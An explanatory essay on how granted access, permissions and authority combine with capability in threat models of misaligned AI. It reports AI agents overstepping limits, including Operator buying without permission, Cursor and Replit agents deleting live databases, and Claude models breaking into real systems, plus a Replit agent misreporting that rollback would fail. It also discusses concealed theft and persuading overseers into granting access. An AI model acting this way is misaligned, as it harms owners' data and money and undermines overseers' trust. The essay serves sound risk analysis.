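# Deployment affordances and AI capability in threat models of misaligned AI

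## Capability, affordance and permission

How much harm an AI system can do depends partly on its abilities and partly on what people have given it access to. Suppose a company uses the same language model, with identical weights, in two places. On the website, the model answers customers' questions in a chat window, and a person decides what to do with the answers. In the accounts department, the model runs as an agent, meaning that a program calls it repeatedly and carries out the actions it outputs. There it reads and sends company email and has the credentials for the payment system. If the model output a fraudulent payment instruction there, the program could carry it out and move money, whereas on the website a person would have to act on the instruction first.

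Researchers describe such dangers with threat models, which are stated paths from an AI system's properties and situation to a specified harm, for example from an agent with payment credentials to an emptied account. Many of the paths that worry AI safety researchers start from a misaligned system, one whose aims or behaviour depart from what its developers and users intend. Misalignment explains why a system might take a harmful step, but not whether it can. In the example, that depends on the agent's payment credentials as well as its weights.

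### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

A 2023 paper from the London evaluation organisation Apollo Research, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, sets out a vocabulary for the difference. Its central term is affordance: a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system, such as internet access or a bank account. The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), coined the noun for what an environment offers a particular animal, so a ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a child. In *Affordances and Design*, Norman recounts how he brought the word into product design, where he cared mostly about which actions users perceive to be possible.

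With affordances in hand, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three sets of behaviour:

- **Absolute capability** is everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot whose weights sit in cold storage, loaded on no machine, still has the absolute capability to converse.
- **Contextual capability** is what a system can do now with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
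- **Reachable capability** is what a system can do now, plus what it could do with affordances it is able to obtain from where it is. GPT-4, in their example, may fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided. Given a browser, it can find a calculator online, so the sum is within its reach.

If B(A) is the set of behaviours that a system could produce with affordances A, and A₀ is the set of affordances it has now, then its contextual capability is B(A₀). Its reachable capability is the union of B(A) over every A that it can get to from A₀, and its absolute capability is the union over all A. Giving the system a new tool enlarges A₀, which can enlarge the contextual and reachable sets but leaves the absolute set unchanged. Training changes the function B. During offline training on a fixed body of text, absolute capability may climb steeply while the system can do nothing except output predictions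 for the current batch.

In these terms, the system in the chat window and the agent in the accounts department have the same absolute capability, but only the agent is contextually capable of making a payment.

The distinction between contextual and reachable capability is imprecise, because it depends on how long a period counts as "now". In the calculator example, the model already has its browser, so one could say that it can do the sum now, in a few more steps. This imprecision matters little for a threat model, because reachable capability is the larger set and the one to worry about. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system that can only exchange text with researchers through a terminal. If it is able enough to talk them into giving it internet access, its contextual capability is small but its reachable capability may be dangerously large.

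The word "any" in the definition of absolute capability is more troublesome. If the hypothetical affordances can include a team of cooperative experts, then a model that can do little more than forward messages is absolutely capable of whatever the experts can do. The concept needs some limit on which affordances count, and in practice evaluators set that limit when they choose which tools to supply in a test. Sharkey and colleagues also acknowledge that a behavioural test can show that a model has an absolute capability, but no number of failed tests can prove that the model lacks it.

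We cannot tell from any of the three sets what a system will do. To describe that, the paper uses propensity, a system's tendency to show one behaviour rather than another. GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but users who got around its refusals obtained it, so the model had the capability to produce such content but a low propensity to do so. Propensity is harder to measure than capability, which testers can establish with one demonstration in any setting. To establish a propensity, they need to know how the system behaves across all settings or a representative sample of them, and the space of settings is enormous.

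Sharkey and colleagues place these notions in a causal chain, working backwards from harm. A system affects the world through its behaviours, which come from its available affordances and its absolute capabilities and propensities. Those capabilities and propensities come from the function that the trained network computes, which Sharkey and colleagues call its mechanistic structure. Learning produces that structure using training data and effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Human decisions affect the chain at several points, through security, the design of deployments and training runs, and the institutions that govern all of these.

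Affordances are thus one step removed from behaviour, and the paper names four things that determine them: how widely people distribute the system; which actuators, interfaces and surrounding software they attach to it; whether it trains offline or online, interacting with an environment; and what guardrails they impose, such as requiring a human to approve any use of money. Sharkey and colleagues therefore regard the line between training and deployment as an imperfect proxy for affordances, since a system that trains online in the real world may already have a dangerous amount of access before anyone releases it.

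### Permission, deployment context and authority

The accounts agent's access to the payment system does not determine whether it may pay any invoice or only those below a certain sum. In a later Apollo Research report on loss of control over AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) added two terms that help here. One is permission, which means authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. In their example, a system can open a social media site and read the posts but has no permission to publish any. A system may also have permission to post but no access to the site, in which case it cannot use the permission until someone supplies the access.

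Stix and colleagues hold that deployment context includes both how people use a system and the environment in which it runs. An army might use one AI system to transliterate archival documents and another to take part in targeting. Both run in the same environment, but only the targeting system works in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction would have severe effects and could spread before anyone had time to respond. They class deployment context, affordances and permissions as extrinsic factors, and capability and propensity as intrinsic ones. They advise policymakers to start with the extrinsic factors.

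Two styles of threat assessment follow from this grouping. A capability-based assessment depends only on what the model can do, so its conclusion must be the same whether the model is deployed in a chat window or in the accounts department. A joint assessment also depends on the affordances and permissions the model is granted.

Permission is ambiguous in a way that matters for misaligned AI. Stix and colleagues define it as a set of authorisations, but they also describe it as whether developers enable a system to use its capabilities. An authorisation can be just a rule, while disabling a capability means putting up a barrier. Suppose the company tells its agent never to pay more than 1,000 euros without approval. If the bank's software rejects larger payments, they are outside the agent's contextual capability. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, larger payments remain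 within its contextual capability, and the company is relying on the agent's propensity to obey. Stix and colleagues mention a real case in which the limit was only a rule. OpenAI had trained its agent Operator to ask before irreversible actions, but Operator, which had the means to buy but not permission, bought something for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option.

Recent work on governing agents also separates capability from permission, and usually assumes a barrier that blocks unauthorised actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that may be technically able to compose a valid order to a broker but whose authorisation prohibits placing one. A governance system outside the model determines which consequential actions go ahead. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, treats capability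 as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its surroundings. A robot that can run a warehouse autonomously is not therefore authorised to operate with equal autonomy in a care home, even though its abilities are the same in both places.

Even an enforced permission does not bound what a system can bring about, because others may act on its behalf. In computer security, *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions are the actions it may perform on things it can access directly. Its authority covers all the effects it may cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, a program called Alice has permission to read a protected file, and another called Bob does not. Alice also has permission to talk to Bob and sends Bob copies of the file.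 Bob now has authority to read the file without having permission, and neither program has broken a rule.

Miller and Shapiro's second example is a program with more access than it needs. A game of Solitaire needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save one file, but on the ordinary operating systems of the time it could do anything its user could, including read the user's email. They trace this to how programs receive access, and compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The cp command receives two file names as text, and because those names could refer to any of the user's files, it must be able to open any file the user can. The cat command, in the form they discuss, receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, so it could do the job with access to nothing else.

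The idea carries over to AI systems if intermediaries can be people as well as programs. Authority then covers all the effects an actor can bring about, directly or through others who act on its requests. If the accounts agent loses its payment credentials but keeps its email account, it still has authority over the company's money as long as a bookkeeper pays whatever the agent requests by email. Miller and Shapiro note that the arrangement of permissions alone gives only a cautious bound on such indirect effects. It can reliably rule an effect out, but otherwise it shows only that the effect might be possible. Narrowing that uncertainty requires knowing how the intermediaries behave, which an assessor can learn about a short program by reading its code but mostly cannot learn about a busy bookkeeper. To be safe, the assessor has to assume that the agent may be able to get the bookkeeper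 to do anything the bookkeeper can do.

### Cases near the boundary

The accounts agent is an easy case because a password is plainly not part of the model, but other additions are harder to classify. As a rough test, an affordance is whatever a different model would inherit if it took over the same role, while capability is whatever the original model would keep if it moved to another one.

**Scaffolding** is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and repeated calls. Sharkey and colleagues say that scaffolding programs, which pass the output of one model instance to another, change the affordances, while the prompts that tell a model how to handle such output shape its capabilities. In a method called Tree of Thought, for instance, one instance proposes several intermediate steps towards an answer and a second evaluates them. The routing between instances would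 count as affordance and the wording of their instructions as capability. In practice the two are supplied together, and the swap test would not separate them, because both would remain if the model were replaced. The split makes sense only because Sharkey and colleagues are describing the AI system, meaning the model plus its standing prompts and retrieval databases, whereas most discussion of capability is about the model alone.

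The same choice of unit determines how to classify **a manual in the system prompt**, the standing text that precedes every user's message. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model with no skill in offensive cyber operations whose system prompt contains the documentation of software for that purpose. The weights do not change, but the system may acquire the skill through in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from material in its prompt. Sharkey and colleagues count this as a change in the system's capabilities, large enough that it could call for a new audit. If the same manual were on a public website and the model had a browser, their definitions would make the manual something the system can reach through an affordance. Its effect may be the same either way. An assessment that reports "the capability" without stating what the system includes is therefore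 ambiguous, and a developer could change how a skill is classified by moving the manual.

**A retrieval database** is a store of documents from which software fetches relevant passages. Its classification depends on how those passages reach the model. Some designs paste them into the prompt, and Sharkey and colleagues would class that database as a parameter of the system. Others feed them in through connections that the network learned in training, which makes the database more like a parameter of the model. Sharkey and colleagues want new evaluations after a change to either kind, and say a single audit is not enough if the database fills up during use. An office file server that the agent may search, and that employees update all day, looks more like an affordance, although the mechanism can be much the same.

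A model may fail at a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when given long computation or many attempts. Stix and colleagues describe capability as the behaviours a system can perform when "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced". On that reading, the ability to solve the problem is part of the model's capability, and the compute budget an operator allots is an affordance. A tester with a small budget therefore measures contextual capability under that budget, and may mistake the result for the model's upper limit. "Sufficiently" is as open-ended as "any" was above, since the description sets no limit on how much computation can be used before an ability no longer counts as the model's own. Reporting the budget with the score removes most of the confusion.

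The last distinction is between **skill at using tools** and access to them. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, lists "Tool Use", the ability to choose the right tool for a subtask, separately from "Tools", the components that connect a model to files, databases and devices. The swap test gives the same result. In practice, one grant often changes both, because a plug-in tends to combine an interface with prompts, or even extra training, that teach the model to use it. Gibson's original point also applies here, since a command line is no use to a system that cannot write commands, just as the ledge is no use to the child as a seat. Because an affordance's value depends on the system's skill at using it, Sharkey and colleagues expected in 2023 that slightly more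 able systems might gain vastly more from scaffolding that the models of the time were too unreliable to exploit.

### Where other authors draw the line

The literature uses the word "capability" on both sides of the boundary between capability and affordance. Khoo and colleagues define capabilities as the actions a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has access to. They list internet search and business transactions as capabilities, but count the system's design and components, including the language model itself, as affordances. This nearly inverts the usage of Sharkey and colleagues, who locate capability chiefly in the model. What Khoo and colleagues call a capability is close to a contextual capability. They sort by action for a practical reason: many products perform web searches, and a single connector to a code repository permits a dozen different actions,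 so an organisation that wrote controls tool by tool would never finish. Sorting by action is more manageable, but it hides whether a risk came from a better model or from a new credential.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) divides AI capabilities into inherent and extrinsic ones. Inherent capabilities belong to the AI itself, whether developers trained them deliberately or they emerged unplanned. Extrinsic capabilities come from external tools such as plug-ins. The division is useful because it separates different causes of growth: more data, more computation and more kinds of input and output raise the risk from inherent capabilities, while more powerful tools and closer connections to them raise the risk from extrinsic ones. The drawback of using one word for both is that an unqualified statement about "AI capabilities"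 covers both kinds.

Legal writing tends to treat what a system is permitted to do as part of what it is able to do. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, which discusses the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, Schuett proposes that regulators define the scope of regulation partly by capabilities, including physical interaction with the environment, making decisions without human involvement, and making decisions with legal effect. He contrasts a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. The two differ in risk, but they could run on the same model, with a payment method as the only difference. *ARC* similarly defines capability as what a system can do given its state, training and hardware, so a robot's arm is part of its capability, whereas Sharkey and colleagues would list the arm among its actuators and hence its affordances.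 Lists of dangerous capabilities also include propensities, as Stix and colleagues observe of the material around the European Code of Practice's definition of loss of control.

In computer security, "capability" has a different meaning. In the tradition that Miller and Shapiro describe, a capability is a reference that designates an object and carries both the permission and the means to access it. Current work on agents still uses the word this way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that agents carry "task-scoped capabilities", each with a named resource, an allowed operation and an expiry date. Unlike a skill, this kind of capability can be revoked instantly. The meaning of "authority" also varies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* uses it for what a principal has authorised, which Miller and Shapiro would call permission.

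"Autonomy" also has two meanings. Gipiškis and colleagues report that some definitions, including one in an international standard for AI terminology, are based on the absence of human oversight, while others are based on the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. That ability is a property of the system, but people decide whether to oversee the system, and they can leave it unsupervised even when it is not competent to work alone.

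## How granted access can replace ability

The substitution claim is that some grants of access lower the minimum ability a system needs to cause a given harm. Without its payment credentials, for example, the accounts agent would first have to obtain them or persuade a bookkeeper to pay, and many systems that can write a payment instruction could do neither.

The claim that access can replace ability needs a threshold, because even a very weak system might succeed by luck. Choose a harm and a probability p that counts as a serious chance of it, and let m(A) be the lowest ability at which a system with affordances A causes that harm with probability at least p. A grant G substitutes for ability if m(A + G) is lower than m(A). Many grants leave m unchanged, and whether one lowers it depends on which path to harm is specified. Access to the canteen menu does not lower m for payment fraud, and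 payment credentials do not lower it for a leak of staff medical records. The notation also simplifies by treating ability as a single quantity, since a less able system may have learned some things that a more able one has not, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

Grants lower m in three ways. Some remove a step from the path, as the credentials do. Others make a step easier. For example, an agent that can search the payment system's manual can look up a format it would otherwise have to guess. Grants can also allow more attempts. An agent that runs all night, or in many copies at once, can fail often and still succeed once, even though no single attempt is easier.

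### A worked example

Measuring how far access can replace ability requires a scale for ability, and the time horizon is a convenient one. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, so GPT-4 completes about half of the tasks that take a human expert that long.

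METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Engineers typically make about four attempts at each task in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, those measurements were missing or unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. METR then runs an AI on the tasks repeatedly, fits a falling curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

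The horizon is only one point on that curve. For the rest, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a rule borrowed from survival analysis. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already come. Then its success rate halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, like the survival of a radioactive atom. For a task of length t and an agent with horizon H:

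success = 2^(−t/H)

If a task is a chain of necessary subtasks and the agent seldom recovers from a failed one, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes Monday's work half the time would then complete both Monday's and Tuesday's work only a quarter of the time.

In an invented example, a harmful path would take a skilled person 20 hours, and the system has a horizon of 2 hours. Its chance of completing the path is 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. If someone grants it a credential that leaves only 4 hours of work, the chance rises to 2^(−2), or 25%. With ten independent attempts, the system's chance of succeeding at least once is about 1% without the credential and 94% with it.

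A better model could do as well without the credential, but it would need a horizon of 10 hours to complete the 20-hour path 25% of the time. That is five times the original horizon, or 2.3 doublings, which would take about nine months if horizons doubled every four months. It would take sixteen months at the doubling time of roughly seven months that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported when it introduced the measure. In general, a grant that shortens the path from t to t′ has the same effect as multiplying the horizon by t/t′.

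Extra attempts help more when the remaining path is easier. On the 20-hour path, ten attempts help as much as raising the horizon from 2 hours to 3. On the 4-hour path, they help as much as raising it from 2 hours to about 48. Allowing retries therefore adds far more risk if the operator has already handed over the credential.

### How far the assumptions hold

The constant failure rate did not last long as a hypothesis. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew it after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with one more parameter, k:

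success = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

This is the old formula when k = 1, and if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the system in the example completes the 20-hour path about 6% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the 4-hour path 35% of the time instead of 25%. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better. With a slope of 0.8, it gives 14% for the 20-hour path and 36% for the 4-hour path.

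The chance of success on the long path therefore varies by a factor of more than a hundred between curves that fit the data almost equally well, so an assessor should not put much weight on any of the three values. The comparison between granting a credential and improving the model is more reliable. All three curves depend only on the ratio of t to H, so cutting the path to a fifth of its length still has the same effect as making the horizon five times longer, provided that the shape of the curve stays the same as models improve. Ord reports that k has changed little over successive models.

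Even Hamilton's result may not describe what happens within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a falling curve of this kind can arise when every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The hard ones account for most of the early failures, so the average failure rate seems to decline. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Using METR's published runs, Zhao finds no evidence of declining rates within tasks and, for the five strongest models in the older data release, some evidence of rising ones. These results depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and in the newer release the evidence for rising rates disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. The variation in difficulty between tasks is the more useful finding for threat models, because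 a horizon curve averages over many tasks, whereas an assessor is usually considering one path, which may be much easier or harder for the system than its length suggests.

On some tasks, success drops suddenly rather than gradually as the work gets longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared curves of success against task length for 36 combinations of model and task. Geometric decay, which a constant failure rate produces, fitted best in 28 of them. The other eight followed a threshold shape, in which strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. On such a task, a grant of access that brings the remaining work below the threshold can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success, while a slightly smaller grant may achieve nothing.

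The credential's effect also depends on which hours of work it replaces. It hardly matters if it replaces sixteen hours of routine work and leaves the part that the system cannot do, but it matters more than the formula implies if it replaces that part. Even on METR's own tasks, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steeply. Shortening a path from 30 minutes to 3 would therefore help a system much less than shortening one from 5 hours to 30 minutes, although both are tenfold cuts.

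The assumption that attempts are independent is worse. If runs were independent, each with the success rate that METR's type of curve assigns to the task's length, a model's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83%. A 25% success rate may therefore mean, in the extreme, that the system always succeeds on a quarter of such paths and never on the others, in which case ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The real figure in the example therefore lies somewhere between 25% and 94%.

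More attempts still help in practice, particularly when the agent learns whether the last one worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks in its main suite. Running many attempts in parallel helped less reliably, and its value varied strongly with task structure and computing budget.

The example also assumes that nobody notices a failure. If each failed attempt instead has a 50% chance of alerting someone who stops the system, the probability of success within up to ten attempts is 40% for the 4-hour path, rather than 94%, and 0.2% for the 20-hour path. Detection thus removes most of the benefit of repeated attempts, but the shorter path is still much more likely to succeed.

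The hardest assumption to defend is that a horizon measured on benchmarks applies to a real path to harm. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other agents and impose few limits on resources. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that agents struggled in messier environments, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to search for information. Outside software, the time a task takes humans may predict little about whether an AI succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships between the two in video understanding and in a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A path that requires persuading a colleague or waiting for an approval has no obvious length in skilled-human hours. The formula is therefore better suited to comparing two grants of access on the same path than to predicting how likely a harm is.

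### Access measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had earlier measured the benefit of such additions in training compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they estimated how much extra training compute would improve a model as much as enhancements added after its main training, including tools, prompts and scaffolding. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Adapting a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

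The survey has cases that resemble two of the three mechanisms. In the first, access to tools makes steps easier. Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. In the second, the system gets more attempts. AlphaCode generates many candidate programs and submits a selection. Its small version, with a million candidates per problem, outperformed a version with about 100 times the training compute and a thousand candidates.

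Compute-equivalent gain can describe the benefit of a calculator, but not of grants that remove a step altogether, which include the most consequential ones. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no meaning where an enhancement allows something that no model could do without it, such as executing code or browsing the web. The payment credentials are a grant of this kind, because no amount of extra training lets a model pay an invoice if its only output is text that nobody acts on.

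The estimates are also rough and now dated. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took scores from the papers that introduced the enhancements, whose authors had reason to pick flattering benchmarks. In several cases, including Toolformer, developers had also trained the model to use the tool, so the estimate reflects both access and skill. Later work has made a single multiplier look less plausible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a change in training method as a function of compute, because an improvement can help more at one scale than another. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated a gain of around 10 on some mathematics and science benchmarks, with great uncertainty, but it measured the effect of training models to reason at length and letting them think for longer, which has little to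 do with tools or credentials.

Davidson and colleagues thought it more promising to compare an agent's scaffold with another scaffold than with a bare model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial coding agents with METR's own default scaffolds, one of which is a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result. Neither agent gave its model a longer time horizon than the default scaffolds did. Once a model has a workable scaffold, a more elaborate one may add nothing.

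The effect of granted access can be converted into an equivalent increase in training compute, but only to within an order of magnitude at best. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives one rate in its title, and a comment under it that uses only GPT models puts the increase in task length at 3.2 times for the same increase in compute. At these rates, the invented credential, which is equivalent to a fivefold longer horizon, would equal 10 to 24 times the training compute. However, the comment relies on four data points, and another commenter expected the relationship to change as reinforcement learning took up more of the cost of training.

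### Where substitution stops

In an extreme thought experiment, someone wires a coin toss to a weapon so that heads fires it. The coin has no ability, but it causes harm half the time because people supplied all the necessary skill when they built the weapon and the wiring. The same is true to a lesser degree whenever granted access saves an AI steps. An AI given the credentials to a bank account, for example, relies on work that somebody has already done, such as setting up the account and winning the bank's trust.

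The other case is an extremely capable model in cold storage, like the chatbot in the previous section. It can do nothing there at any level of ability, so m(A), in the earlier notation, does not exist. Although access can replace all of the ability a harm requires, some access is always necessary.

Between these ends, access and ability are often both substitutes and complements. A grant substitutes for ability when it lets a weaker system reach the same probability of harm as a stronger system without it, and complements ability when a stronger system gains more from the same grant. A single credential can do both, as the worked example shows when the horizon varies.

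| Time horizon | Success on the 20-hour path, without the credential | Success on the 4-hour path, with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | practically 0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 2 hours | 0.1% | 25% | 25 |
| 10 hours | 25% | 76% | 51 |
| 50 hours | 76% | 95% | 19 |

The credential gives the weakest system almost no help, because that system cannot do even four hours of work. The gain grows with ability until the horizon reaches about 7 hours, then shrinks because a very able system would probably have succeeded without the credential. Davidson and colleagues saw the rising part of this pattern in their survey, where larger models often benefited more from enhancements and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools at all.

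This is why a weak system with broad access is unlikely to exploit it deliberately. It would have to recognise what the access makes possible, form a plan and carry it out, and a credential doesn't provide those abilities. Concealment makes the task harder. To divert money unnoticed, the system would have to keep the accounts plausible for as long as people might look at them. One slip could end the attempt, so it would need to be much more than 50% reliable. Under Ord's original formula, an agent is 99% reliable only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as its horizon. For a horizon of 2 hours, that is less than two minutes of human work. With k = 0.6 it is about six seconds, though Ord considers such high-reliability figures deeply uncertain.

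An agent can cause harm by mistake without a plan or anything to hide. It can misread a decimal point and send 50,000 euros instead of 500, and a less able agent is more likely to do so. For accidents, the minimum ability may be close to zero once the access is in place, and greater ability can lower the risk. Writing about much larger harms, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people connect them to consequential decisions, and that dangerous behaviour does not require malevolence. They also warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access into one universal risk score, because the importance of each differs from path to path. For example, if the accounts agent runs on a weak model, its payment credentials mostly create a risk of accidents. If the company later swaps in a much stronger model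 and leaves the credentials unchanged, accidents may become rarer while deliberate, concealed theft becomes possible.

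## Tools, credentials and network access

A language model's only output is text. In the accounts department, several things that other people have set up turn that text into a payment, and without each of them the agent would need an additional ability.

### From text to effect

1. **The tool call.** Developers list the available tools in the prompt, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. One might be called "pay invoice" and take an account number and an amount. To use it, the model outputs the tool's name with the inputs filled in, in a fixed format. No money has moved yet, but the model did not have to discover what the payment system can do or how to address it.
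2. **The software that executes the call.** The scaffold recognises the format, runs the matching code, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Without this software a person would have to read the output and act on it, so the model would need to persuade somebody. The returned result also exposes errors, which gives the model a chance to correct a wrong account number and try again.
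3. **The credential.** The code sends the bank a password, key or token with the request. The bank's server checks that the credential is valid and covers the action, but has no way of knowing why the model produced the request. A system without a credential would have to steal one, trick someone into handing it over or find a flaw in the server.
4. **The network.** The request has to reach the server. If a firewall lets the agent's machine connect only to the bank, the agent cannot contact anyone else. On an open connection it has no barrier to get past, and it can also reach strangers, free services and software that the company never chose to give it.

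Open network access is harder to assess than tools or credentials, because nobody can list in advance everything it would let a system do.

All four links were in place on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before release. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk. Railway's interface ran requests from any authenticated caller, so it treated the agent just as it would have treated an automated deployment job. Railway later recovered the data.

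The model had to recognise that the token was useful and write a valid request. A much weaker coding model could probably have done that. Without the token, the agent would have had to break into Railway, which is far harder.

### Same model, different surroundings

We cannot measure how much difference a grant made in an incident, because nobody reruns the incident without it. Some benchmarks give better evidence because they keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it. The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions and that people can solve completely. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's flagship model on two harnesses, which are the scaffolds that testers use. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness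 also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best result on the second harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Both harnesses gave Astra the same level of access to the outside world. They differed in scaffolding, mainly in how much the model retains, so the comparison doesn't measure what a credential or an internet connection would add. It shows how far a tester can underestimate a model by testing it with only one scaffold.

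The table also compares inference budgets, meaning how much computation the model may use while it works. On the Standard harness, raising the effort setting from low to max more than tripled the score, although the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low. On the other harness, the setting made almost no difference. Whether extra reasoning helped therefore depended on whether the scaffold kept the results of that reasoning. The effort setting is also a poor measure of spending, since the max run on the Standard harness cost little more than half as much as the medium one.

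OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made a similar claim about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attributing its gain to retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same. METR's finding that commercial coding agents did no better than its default scaffolds is compatible with both results if the default scaffolds already retained what the models needed.

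Harness differences can easily be mistaken for progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol got that score on the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra, the newer model, was still far better, but more than a third of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

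ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them with its human testers' results, because the testers had no code interpreter.

Studies of cyber tasks show that models given the same tools use them differently. *HackWorld* (2025) tested whether agents that operate a computer through its screen could find and exploit flaws in web applications. It varied the format in which agents saw the screen and set limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. Tool use differed more between models than between screen formats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, called at least one tool in 89% to 94% of its runs and averaged four to six calls, while other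 models engaged with the task as well or better with fewer calls. The number of tool calls is therefore a poor measure of how much a system gains from its access.

*RangeFactory* (2026) gives every agent the same tools, 300 turns and one hour per run, and varies what the agent knows beforehand and the network around its target. Its benchmark has 1,148 simulated networks, built by placing each of 287 attack chains in four network contexts. Refusing and running out of budget both count as failures, so a low score may reflect unwillingness as well as inability. An assessor who treats such a score as a measure of ability would underestimate a model that refuses in the test but complies elsewhere.

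### Access left open

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the product. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent acted during a declared freeze on changes and despite instructions to wait for human approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases.

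The damage resulted almost entirely from the agent's access. A much weaker model, or a faulty script with no AI, could have issued the same destructive database command. No technical barrier enforced the freeze, just as none enforces the accounts agent's payment limit when it exists only in the instructions. The agent created a second risk by writing that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but he might have lost it permanently if he had believed the agent.

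Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

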